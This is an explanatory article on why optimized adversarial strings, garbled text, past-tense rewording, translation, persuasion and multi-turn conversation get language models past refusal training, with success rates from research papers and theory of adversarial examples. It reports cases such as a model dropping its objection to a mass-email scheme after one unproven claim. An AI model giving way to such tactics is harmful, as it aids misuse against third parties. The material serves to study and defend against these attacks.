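# Why optimized inputs can override safety training that resists ordinary instructions

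## What are optimized inputs, and what are they said to override?

An optimized input is an input to a machine learning model that a computer search finds by scoring many candidates on how strongly each pushes the model towards a target output. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the input is usually text, and the target is often a reply that the developer has trained the model not to give. In 2023, researchers showed that such a search could find short strings of text, often meaningless to a human reader, that made chatbots answer harmful requests they otherwise refused. Researchers still disagree about why these strings work when a plain request fails.

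### How a language model acquires a default

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a technical primer, puts typical vocabularies at tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens and gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. Developers usually build the vocabulary with an algorithm that finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, adds a new symbol for that pair, and repeats. In a toy example from *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical introduction, the pair "dc" occurs twice in "dcddc", so the algorithm adds the symbol "e" for that pair and the sequence becomes "ede". In real vocabularies, the most common words end up as single tokens. This procedure doesn't restrict the order of tokens, so any sequence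 of them is a legal input, even one that nobody would write.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again, building a reply one token at a time. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that these probabilities fit a very large body of text. A model at this stage continues documents, but it does not consistently help users or refuse their requests.

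Those habits come from post-training, which uses far less data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens. The team then trained the smaller of the versions that reason before answering on about 2.27 million demonstrations, each a prompt with a good answer to imitate. Roughly 90,000 of these, or 4%, came from safety datasets. Next, the team used 200,000 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. About 12,000 of those prompts concerned safety. The team then used reinforcement learning on about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. In this stage, the model generates answers, an automatic checker or another model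 scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains a rule such as "refuse requests for weapons" into a model's weights. In the first stage, the model receives a risky prompt together with the written safety policy and an instruction to consult it. The developers record the model's reasoning and answers, discard unsafe answers, and then train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers from the prompt alone. The model then follows the policy without having it in the input. A reinforcement learning stage refines this behaviour. The reward used to depend on whether the model had correctly complied or refused. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A clearly dangerous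 answer therefore receives zero reward however useful it is, while a refusal that offers safe alternatives can score well. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research towards such constructive answers, though training models to refuse has been the most common approach to safety.

A trained disposition, or trained default, is a behaviour that post-training has made the model's usual response to a kind of input. Most attack experiments test the refusal of harmful requests, which works well against direct requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) put 100 harmful requests to 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, and the models refused nearly all of them. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden behaviour. As a baseline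 for attacks to beat, Arditi and colleagues report that simply asking succeeded on 0 to 0.5% of a second set of 159 requests for three Llama-2 models, and on 7 to 9.5% for three Qwen models. The rate also depends on who or what judges the replies, so differences of a few percentage points between papers are seldom meaningful.

A model that refuses a request may still have the information. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training only makes that knowledge accessible. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures this by looking for the shortest program that, with access to a pretrained model, reaches a given score on a task. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong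 performance. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so applying the result to refusal is an extrapolation, though it fits what attackers report. A string of a few dozen tokens cannot teach a model chemistry, but if the model learned chemistry in pretraining, the string only has to change whether the model shares it.

### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

The search methods are older than chatbots. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier, a network that assigns a label to a picture, give a wrong label by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. Inputs constructed to make a model err are called adversarial examples, and they are typically made by slightly changing an input that the model handles correctly. Szegedy's group used a slow numerical optimizer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial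 Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) introduced a much faster method, which works out whether making each pixel lighter or darker increases the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases it. In the paper's best-known illustration, a classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the shift and "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it.

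Goodfellow and colleagues also tested images of handwritten digits, allowing a larger change that still left the digits readable to people. One kind of network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its effects on the classifier's score tend to cancel out. The damage comes from how the change is chosen, which is the first reason to treat search as a separate ingredient.

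The same paper also contains an early version of the second ingredient, the idea that adversarial examples lie away from normal data. It compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a convincing front that collapses when one visits points "that do not have high probability in the data distribution". On this view, the altered panda is an unusual input, even though it looks ordinary. This idea has outlasted the paper's mathematical explanation, that networks behave too much like straight-line functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported measurements that contradict that explanation's basic assumption.

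### From images to chatbots

Whether chatbots shared the weakness depended on what an attacker was assumed to be able to do. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a malicious user, who wants a forbidden answer, from a malicious third party, who plants text in, say, an email that someone else's AI assistant will read. The researchers wanted to measure worst-case behaviour, so they searched for any input that worked. Their searches had white-box access, meaning that they could read the model's weights and gradients, whereas a black-box attacker sees only the model's responses. The attacker could change only the user's message, not the markers after it that end the user's turn and open the model's.

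The first tests used two existing methods of searching over text, which could choose up to thirty tokens to make the model produce a short toxic phrase. On GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, the better method succeeded in 84% of cases when its tokens came after the question. On Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training, it succeeded in 8%, and the other method in 1%. When the tokens came before the question, the two rates on Vicuna were 6% and 0%.

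Those low numbers are weak evidence that safety training works, because the search methods often miss solutions that exist. Carlini and colleagues showed this by using brute force to find strings that made GPT-2 produce a particular unlikely token, then giving the search methods the same problem. The better method solved 11% of these problems, and only 31% when it had ten times as many tokens to work with. With the tokens before the question, it succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA, which is less often than on Vicuna. Safety training cannot explain that result, because LLaMA had none. In the other arrangement, though, attacks succeeded on LLaMA in 61% of cases and on Vicuna in 8%, so safety training may have had some effect.

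Some models accept images along with text, and images are easier to optimize because a pixel's brightness can change by tiny steps, whereas a token can only be swapped for another token. Carlini and colleagues started with an image of random pixels and adjusted it until the model began its reply with the target phrase. This worked in 100% of cases on all four model versions they tried, including one trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences. Their toxicity test was crude, since it only checked whether the reply contained certain words. Still, the result showed that inputs overriding the default exist and that a good enough search can find them. They conjectured that better text searches would also find such inputs for models that read only text.

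The confirmation came later that year. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for a suffix, a string to add after a harmful request, that would make the model begin its reply by agreeing. The search problem fits in one line:

$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s \in V^{n}} \; P_{\theta}(y \mid x, s)$$

Here x is the request, s is a string of n tokens from the vocabulary V, θ is the model's weights, and y is the target response. P is the probability that the model replies with y when its input is x followed by s. It is the product of the same next-token probabilities that the model computes in ordinary use. The target can be just the opening words of a harmful response, because a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue it, as Carlini and colleagues had already observed.

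Tokens are discrete, but the model converts each one into a list of numbers. The gradient measures how small changes in those numbers would affect the target's probability, which gives a rough estimate of which token swaps would help. The search tries some of the promising swaps on the model and keeps the best.

Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix against many requests at once and against two versions of Vicuna. The suffix also worked on other open models, and on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude through their public interfaces, without access to those models' weights. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT while the group was discussing its results on Meta's open chatbot, and the group was surprised when it worked. Matt Fredrikson, another member of the group, thought the direct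 harm from a chatbot's objectionable text "may not be especially severe" at the time and worried more about systems that act without human supervision.

### How many strings there are

A count of the possible strings shows why many people expect such a search to end up far from ordinary language. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A string of twenty tokens is about eighty characters of English, one shortish sentence. The number of possible strings of that length is

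$$128{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{102}.$$

Most of these strings are junk. Suppose, for illustration, that the preceding words in natural text leave about twenty plausible choices for each token, though the real number varies by position. There would then be 20^20, or about 10^26, natural strings, which is one in every 10^76 possible strings. With a hundred plausible choices per token, there would be 10^40 natural strings, still a tiny fraction of the total.

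Training data cover very little of either set. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens contain at most 5.9 trillion different runs of twenty tokens, or about one in 18 trillion of the natural strings on the illustrative figure. Post-training, with two to three million prompts, covers far less and includes almost nothing outside the natural set. Trying every natural string at a billion a second would take about three billion years, so the search needs guidance. If that guidance is based only on the probability of the target, it does nothing to keep the search among natural strings.

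The count does not show how many of the 10^102 strings override a default, which could be a handful or an enormous number. Absence from the training data also cannot be the whole explanation, because almost every natural request is absent too, and models refuse harmful requests in wordings that were not in their training data. An explanation has to account for why refusal generalizes to new sentences but not to certain nonsense strings.

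### Two ideas in one claim

Explanations of that kind usually rely on two terms, "off-distribution" and "data manifold." A distribution assigns a probability to every possible input. The training distribution describes the process that produced the training data, and an off-distribution input is one that this process would almost never produce. The data manifold is a geometric version of the same idea. It is the low-dimensional region of input space that real data are assumed to lie on or near, much as people live on the surface of the Earth and not throughout the space around it. The manifold idea suits images better than text, because strings of tokens are separate points with nothing in between. For a language model, the manifold therefore has to lie among the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. Each token's list has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 3 model and 16,384 in the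 largest.

Neither term implies an attacker. A person who types at random produces an off-distribution input without any search. A search limited to fluent sentences produces an optimized input that may look ordinary, and ordinary language can also break defaults without any search. The remedies may differ too. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, points out that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model that natural changes in the data do not imply. A model could handle every odd input that users happen to send and still fail on one that an attacker searched for.

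Optimized inputs, which are found by search, are said to override trained defaults that withstand natural instructions because these inputs lie outside the distribution on which the defaults were learned. But an input can be found by search and still resemble the training data, or differ from that data without being found by search.

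## Do trained defaults hold against ordinary language?

An input may or may not be found by optimization, and it may or may not read like ordinary language, which gives four combinations. The usual claim that optimized strings override trained defaults, while natural instructions leave them intact, covers only two of these, strange text that was optimized and ordinary text that was not.

| | No search against the model | Found by a search |
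|---|---|---|
| Looks natural | A harmful request reworded in the past tense | A fluent passage that an optimizer built token by token |
| Looks unnatural | A request with its letters scrambled at random | A meaningless suffix from a gradient-guided search |

All four cells contain inputs that override defaults, so an input does not have to be both searched for and strange, like those in the bottom-right cell. For the top-right cell, *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) added a preference for fluent text to a token-by-token search and still overrode the defaults of several open models, although some strings that a model scored as fluent looked like nonsense to people.

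The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. Scrambling a request once at random involves no search, but trying a thousand scrambled versions and keeping the one that works is a crude search. Being "natural" is also a poor proxy for being similar to the training data. A request in Zulu is ordinary language to Zulu speakers, but safety training may contain hardly any Zulu.

### Five attacks on two models

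In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) ran attacks from several of these cells on the same two chat models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They were testing a new defence, distributional adversarial training, but also reported results without it. Another model scored each reply to 100 harmful requests from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and they counted an attack as successful on a request if at least one reply scored above 0.5.

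| Attack | What the model receives | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct asking | The plain request, 1,000 times | 33% | 27% |
| Automated rewording | Versions that another language model writes and revises over 20 rounds | 30% | 45% |
| Gradient-guided suffix | The request plus an optimized string | 39% | 92% |
| Random perturbation | 1,000 randomly garbled copies of the request | 99% | 98% |
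| Diffusion prompts | Natural-looking prompts sampled from a different kind of language model | 98% | 99% |

The figures for direct asking are easy to misread. A chat model picks each token partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal 999 times and an answer once. Suppose that a request has a one in a thousand chance of a harmful reply, and that the replies are independent. The chance of at least one harmful reply in 1,000 tries is then

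$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

The 33% success rate therefore means that Llama-3-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 1,000 tries for 33 of the 100 requests, not that it complied a third of the time. For each of the other 67, it gave none, which suggests that the chance per try was below about 0.3%. That is a firm default against plain requests. But a test with one reply per request can miss weaknesses that a patient user would find by asking repeatedly.

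Random perturbation scrambles words, changes capital letters and swaps characters, without using the model's weights. It is the fairest comparison with direct asking, because both attacks get 1,000 tries. Garbling the text raised success from a third of requests to nearly all on Llama-3-8B, and from 27% to 98% on Qwen2.5-14B. This is good evidence that unusual text weakens refusal even when the text hasn't been optimized to produce a harmful answer. Some of the gain may come from variety, though, since a thousand different prompts give the model more chances to fail than one prompt repeated a thousand times.

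The diffusion prompts are generated from harmful replies. An ordinary language model works from left to right, so it can produce a reply to a given prompt but cannot easily work backwards. A diffusion language model learns prompts and replies together and can fill in whichever is missing. Researchers can therefore give it a harmful reply and have it fill in a prompt that might have come before it, without needing gradients from the model under attack. Hu and colleagues drew on a pool of 1,024 such prompts and succeeded on 98% and 99% of the requests. The method is meant to produce natural text and works as well as random garbling, though the prompts vary in linguistic quality and not all of them would pass for human writing.

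The gradient-guided suffix, the attack that made the subject famous, gives the least consistent result. On Qwen2.5-14B it succeeded on 92% of the requests, against 27% for direct asking, as the usual claim predicts. On Llama-3-8B it succeeded on 39%, against 33% for direct asking, a difference of six requests out of a hundred, which is too small to mean much. The comparison somewhat understates how well the suffixes work, because direct asking got 1,000 randomly sampled replies per request, while each candidate suffix got only the model's single most predictable reply. Even so, someone who tested only Llama-3-8B would have little reason to think optimized suffixes are special. Both models date from 2024, and both failed on all 100 requests against at least one of the attacks.

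### Model-specific and data-specific prompts

Hu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of prompt to explain why diffusion prompts work on both models while the suffixes work well on only one. A data-specific prompt could plausibly come before harmful text in real writing. Since developers train different models on much of the same text, such a prompt tends to work on many of them. A model-specific prompt triggers harmful output in one model even though harmful text would be unlikely to follow it in real writing, so it rarely works on other models.

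The definition can be put in terms of probability. Let q(x) be the probability of the prompt x in real text. Among all the prompts in real text that lead to a harmful reply, the share made up by x is

$$\tilde{q}(x) = q(x \mid \text{harmful reply}) \propto q(x)\; q(\text{harmful reply} \mid x).$$

A data-specific prompt has a high value of q̃(x). Let p̃₁(x) and p̃₂(x) be the corresponding quantities for two models. If both models have learned the data well, then p̃₁(x) ≈ p̃₂(x) ≈ q̃(x), and the prompt transfers. For a prompt specific to the first model, p̃₁(x) is larger than q̃(x) and much larger than p̃₂(x).

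The right-hand side is a product, so a prompt scores highly only if people write it reasonably often and harmful text follows it reasonably often. A string that nobody would write has q(x) near zero, so it cannot be data-specific, whatever its effect on a model. The distinction therefore matches the rows of the first table more closely than its columns.

Nobody can compute q̃(x) directly, so the evidence comes from testing whether prompts made for one model transfer to others. Hu and colleagues tried prompts they had made for Llama-3-8B on five other models, two of which had extra defences. The diffusion prompts transferred considerably better than the gradient-guided suffixes or the random perturbations. The distinction between model-specific and model-unspecific prompts is one of degree, however, since the suffixes that Zou and colleagues found in 2023 also worked on chatbots whose weights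 they had never seen. Random perturbation is also hard to classify. The procedure does not take the model into account, and Hu and colleagues call it "model-unspecific" in one passage, but they class the resulting prompts as model-specific because the successful ones seldom work on other models.

They also describe past-tense requests both as "in-distribution exploits" and as inputs just outside the distribution seen in training, which shows that "off-distribution" is ambiguous. Both descriptions can be true because these requests are ordinary human language, familiar to the model from pretraining, but the limited set of examples used in safety training does not cover them.

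### Changing the wording

The best-known demonstration, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024), used a language model to reword harmful requests as questions about how people did these things in the past. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests. With twenty past-tense rewordings of each request, the rate was 88%. Extra training on past-tense examples could restore the refusals, which suggests that the original training had left out requests in that form.

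Translation produced a similar result a year earlier. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests into languages with little text online. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of the requests in at least one of several such languages. Souly and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, later tried the attack with Scots Gaelic and found the answers much less useful than the published success rate implied. These results concern models that OpenAI has long since replaced. Hu and colleagues still listed both weaknesses as unsolved in February 2026, but did not test either attack themselves.

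*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each request asked for help making one of six regulated substances. Each persuasive prompt used one of seven principles, such as authority or shared identity, and was paired with a control prompt of similar length and tone that left the principle out. Over 126,000 conversations, 500 for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, the models complied 35.3% of the time with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

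All seven principles had an effect. The largest came from commitment, in which the user gets an answer to a milder request before making the real one. It raised compliance from 47% to 83%, whereas praising the model raised it only from 19% to 26%. Effects in single cases could be larger. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when the prompt attributed a question about a steroid to a woman the listener had never seen before, and 66% when it attributed the question to "your sister".

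Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models refused only some of the time, because persuasion cannot show an effect on a request that always gets the same response. The 35.3% baseline therefore does not describe how these models treat harmful requests in general. The experiment shows that social cues can tip a borderline case, but leaves open whether they can overcome a refusal that is otherwise certain.

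The control prompts covered the same substances and models and contained no deliberate persuasion, yet compliance ranged from 19% for one principle's controls to 57% for another's. That spread of 38 percentage points is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. Some control prompts introduced the model as a chemistry student, and others formatted the request as a message to a piece of software. For borderline requests, such incidental choices seem to matter at least as much as the persuasion principle being tested.

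### Longer conversations and real attackers

An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reported that human testers who could hold a conversation succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests, against defended models that had held automated single-message attacks to single-digit success rates. The testers were people rather than software and could send more than one message, so we can't tell from these results how much each difference contributed.

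Commercial models show the same tendency. In May 2026, Cisco published tests of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) gives attack success rates of 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages, depending on the model, and 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations. The models ranked differently in the two tests, so a model's resistance to single messages is a poor guide to its resistance over a conversation.

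All of these figures come from researchers, but in August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, published an analysis of prompts that criminals had typed. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex store logs of their users' prompts, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had accidentally exposed theirs online. Mostly, the hackers said they were allowed to do what they were asking for, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or technical trickery. Some hackers claimed to own the equipment they were targeting, or described an attack as part of a "bug bounty", a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. Others divided a project into parts that each looked harmless, or stored a general authorization in the assistant's long-term memory so it applied to every later session.

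In one log, a model abandoned a default mid-conversation after a single false claim, made in ordinary language with no optimized input. The operator of a bulk email system was preparing to email tens of millions of addresses and asked whether this was legal. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator replied, without any proof, that the addresses belonged to former users of his own service. The model then reversed its judgement, declaring that "the ethical question evaporates", and volunteered an innocent explanation for data file names that pointed to other companies.

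In other logs, models did resist. One refused to keep helping a man who apparently controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, though it had already written the basic tools for him. Models demanded proof of authorization from several users who asked for attacks on a company's systems. Another user gave up on a model that kept refusing and switched to one without safety training, which did the work.

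The logs are good evidence of which methods some real attackers use, but weak evidence of how often those methods work. Cisco Talos could study only people careless enough to leave their files exposed, and its report gives no overall success rate. Much of the work was also dual-use, because a tool that tests a network's defences can attack it too. Such a request would often be legitimate if the user really owned the network. In those cases a false claim of ownership mostly makes the request look like one the default allows, rather than overriding the default.

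### Where defaults hold

Developers' tests from 2026 show that plain requests and blunt commands seldom work on the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports a test in which users try to override the developer's instructions, which are supposed to take priority, for example by trying to make the model ignore its rules. Astra resisted 99.99% of the attempts. An automated attacker wrote them, and OpenAI had used the same approach to train the model, so the figure may overstate how well Astra resists unfamiliar attacks.

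OpenAI replaced its older refusal tests with harder ones drawn from real use because the older tests had become too easy for its models. In July 2026 Anthropic likewise reported that Claude Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to harmful single-message requests at a high rate, while seldom refusing harmless requests.

Newer models have also become better at resisting deliberate attempts to get around their training. On OpenAI's own set of such attacks in cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% of the time. Part of the difference reflects the choice of prompts, because OpenAI's standard jailbreak tests use attacks written to defeat earlier models. Persuasion has also become less effective. In the Wharton group's preliminary study, which asked an older model, GPT-4o mini, to insult the user, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%.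 That increase is more than twice the one in the later study, but the two are hard to compare because the earlier request was milder.

Many published attacks in natural language do not work well. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models released between 2023 and 2025. In one experiment, they added a passage in plain English to the end of the user's message, written to sound like a model reasoning its way towards compliance. This raised the attack success rate by only 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points. When they placed the same kind of passage at the start of the model's own reply, which some services allow, the rate rose by 34.6 to 41.4 points. The wording was ordinary in both positions, but in the second the model processed it as the beginning of its own answer rather than as something a user had said.

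The same group examined 56 published techniques for overcoming refusals. The three most effective families were role-play, instructions inserted into the request, and gradient-guided suffixes. So optimized strings are among the strongest methods on recent open models, but so are the first two families, which need no optimization.

A model can also stop refusing without becoming useful. Souly and colleagues found that many published jailbreaks did much worse than their inventors had reported when the scoring accounted for answer quality. The methods that removed refusals best also tended to make the model less capable. Hu and colleagues used the same scoring method, so empty answers are less likely to explain their high figures for garbled text and diffusion prompts.

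### Conflicts between norms

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière offers an explanation of why ordinary language can override trained defaults. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but some requests bring these norms into conflict. For example, a student who wants a practice opponent for a debate has a good reason to ask for help, but the position the model would have to argue may be hateful. According to Millière, the model has no reliable way to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Its response depends on which trained disposition the wording activates more strongly, so an attacker can get a harmful response by making helpfulness more prominent.

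Millière regards conflicts between norms as "by far the most effective and recalcitrant mechanism". He recognizes other methods, including disguising a request, giving the model examples of bad behaviour to imitate, and assigning it a persona, but thinks many of them succeed partly by creating such conflicts. On this view, an attack doesn't need strange characters or a search, because it uses dispositions the model acquired in training.

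Millière argues that models readily identify the same absurd stories as implausible when asked to judge them, so a failure to notice the absurdity doesn't fully explain why they comply. He adds that the debate request would pose a real conflict even if every word of it were true. He also gives examples from DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025. In several of them, the model's written reasoning included a safety concern, but its final answer complied anyway.

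The theory fits the Talos logs well, because a claim of ownership or a bug-bounty label gives the model a reason to help and makes the harm seem less likely, without hiding what the user wants. It doesn't explain random perturbation well. Scrambling the letters of a request adds no reason to comply, yet it worked on nearly every request against both models that Hu and colleagues tested. The model probably still understands the scrambled request well enough to answer it but no longer recognizes it as one to refuse. Millière also describes this mechanism, under the heading of obfuscation, but it involves no conflict between norms.

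He argues mainly from worked examples, so his ranking of the mechanisms is not based on measured success rates. His account also still depends partly on unfamiliarity. He argues that the conflicts succeed in contexts unlike those in the safety training data, where the model has no learned response. The text may be ordinary even though the combination of considerations is new. OpenAI's recent results count somewhat against his conclusion that current methods are a "nonstarter" for preventing misuse, although he considers training models to reason about written safety policies a promising direction.

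The usual claim that safety training resists ordinary instructions is therefore too broad. Trained defaults hold well against plainly worded harmful requests and blunt orders to abandon the default. They are much less reliable when the wording, the stated circumstances or the course of the conversation changes, and they can fail without a search for an effective prompt or any strange-looking text. Optimized strings differ because they can work without a pretext that a person would recognize, and on some models they work far more often than repeated requests.

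## How does a network treat inputs unlike its training data?

The training data contains almost nothing like garbled requests or meaningless suffixes. Training adjusts a network until it behaves well on its data, but does not directly limit what it does on other inputs. According to the data-manifold account, adversarial examples result from this lack of a direct limit. Researchers have developed this account mostly for image classifiers and small networks, where they can state exactly which directions lead away from the data and calculate how the network responds when an input moves in those directions.

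### A linear example

Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The total is w·x, where x is the input and w is the list of weights, and its sign determines which of two labels the model gives. Suppose also that every training input lies in a 10-dimensional subspace, a flat sheet through the origin, and that the numbers in an input are typically about 1 in size. An input then has a length of about √1000, or 32.

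Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that most reduces the error. The error on a training input xᵢ with label yᵢ (+1 or −1) depends on the weights only through w·xᵢ, so its gradient is a multiple of xᵢ:

$$\nabla_w L(y_i\, w \cdot x_i) = L'(y_i\, w \cdot x_i)\, y_i\, x_i$$

Each update therefore adds some multiple of a training input to the weights. After any number of updates,

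$$w_{\text{final}} = w_{\text{start}} + \sum_i a_i x_i .$$

The sum lies in the 10-dimensional sheet because every xᵢ does, so training never changes the part of the starting weights that points in the other 990 directions. That part has no effect on the training error, since the training inputs are zero in those directions.

A common choice is to draw each starting weight at random with variance 1/1000. The frozen part then has a squared length of about 990/1000, so its length is about 1. Suppose the trained model outputs 2 for some input. Moving the input a distance t directly against the frozen weights lowers the output by about t, so a step of about 2 cancels it. This step is about 6% of the input's length, or a change of about 0.06 in each of the 1,000 numbers. The altered input still matches the original in all ten directions spanned by the data.

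A random off-data step of the same length would typically change the output by only about 0.06, because little of the step would lie along the one direction in which the frozen weights point. An attacker who can compute the gradient can find that direction immediately.

The frozen weights left over from the random start can also be larger than the useful ones. To produce an output of 2 from an input of length 32, the weights within the sheet need a length of only 0.06, provided they line up with the input. The frozen weights would then be about sixteen times as long. If the starting weights are ten times smaller, the attacker's step has to be ten times longer, about 20, which is nearly two thirds of the input's length. The model's answers on ordinary data can be the same in both cases, so an accuracy test would not reveal which starting weights the developer used.

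### Networks with two layers

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that something similar happens in a simple neural network. Their network has m neurons. Each neuron computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, and the network combines the results:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x)$$

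The proof assumes that the data lie in a flat subspace, with ℓ of the d input directions leading off it. Gradient descent, plain or stochastic, trains only the first-layer weights wᵢ, which start out random with variance 1/d, while the outer weights uᵢ stay fixed. ℓ must also be many times larger than the number of neurons. The proof assumes nothing about how many training points there are or how they are arranged within the subspace.

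Under these assumptions, with high probability over the random start, an off-data step z reverses the label of an input x₀ from the subspace, and its length is at most

$$\|z\| \;\le\; 8\sqrt{2}\;\, |N(x_0)| \;\frac{m}{k}\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}} .$$

Here k is the number of neurons that are active on x₀ and push towards the opposite label. If k is a fixed share of the neurons and ℓ a fixed share of the directions, the step grows only with the network's output, while a typical input's length grows with √d. Outputs stay small for the training examples nearest the boundary, because the error hardly falls once an example is safely on the right side. In high enough dimensions, the step for these examples is therefore short compared with the input. The step also has the same direction for every input, except that its sign reverses between the two labels.

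The theorem is better evidence of how the step scales than of its actual length. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the condition on the neurons limits the network to at most four neurons. If a quarter of them count towards k, the guaranteed step for an output of 2 is about 90, nearly three times the input's length. The guaranteed step is shorter than the input's length only above about 8,000 dimensions. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition on the neurons as a limitation of their proof technique, and saw the same pattern in experiments with deeper networks.

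Two proposed remedies shrink the leftover weights. The first is to initialize the weights with a variance of 1/d² instead of 1/d, which makes the network so insensitive off the data that reversing its output should take a step about as long as the input itself. The second is L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. With step size η and penalty strength λ, each update multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, so after T updates they are (1 − ηλ)^T of their initial size.

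They tried the first remedy on a three-layer network and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after projecting the digits onto 32 dimensions. Unrestricted attacks and attacks restricted to off-data directions then needed larger changes to the input, while attacks restricted to the data subspace needed about the same change as before. So unrestricted attacks on this network had relied largely on the leftover weights.

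Real images do not lie in a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The same group found that 98 directions hold 90% of the variance and 216 hold 95%, so the other directions hold a little too. A curved manifold can also bend through every direction, in which case no weight stays frozen. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when a short step perpendicular to a curved manifold reverses the label.

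*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) objects that the frozen weights matter only because training stops early. If training ran forever, the trained weights would keep growing while the frozen ones stayed the same size and eventually had no influence. Real training always stops, so the objection limits the theorem but doesn't refute it.

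Haldar and colleagues' own theorem does not depend on the network's random initial weights. They assume that the data form clusters, and that every member of a cluster shares the same small random shift away from the low-dimensional signal. The network learns weights in the off-data directions from these shifts. On ordinary data, those weights only add a constant for each cluster, but an attacker can exploit them by changing an input in those directions. Under these assumptions, networks become easier to fool as the gap grows between the number of input dimensions and the number in which the data vary. They estimate that MNIST images vary in 13 to 38 of 784 dimensions, depending on the method, and CIFAR-10 images in 9 to 32 of 3,072.

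Two further results suggest that the linear example is more realistic than it looks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that networks with entirely random weights already have adversarial examples. For an ordinary network with d inputs, the change needed is roughly 1/√d of the input's length, and the step in the linear example scales the same way. Any part of a network that training leaves random may keep this weakness. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that two-layer networks trained on data in a flat subspace are almost linear in the off-data directions, over about the distance from an input to its adversarial example.

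### Tilted boundaries

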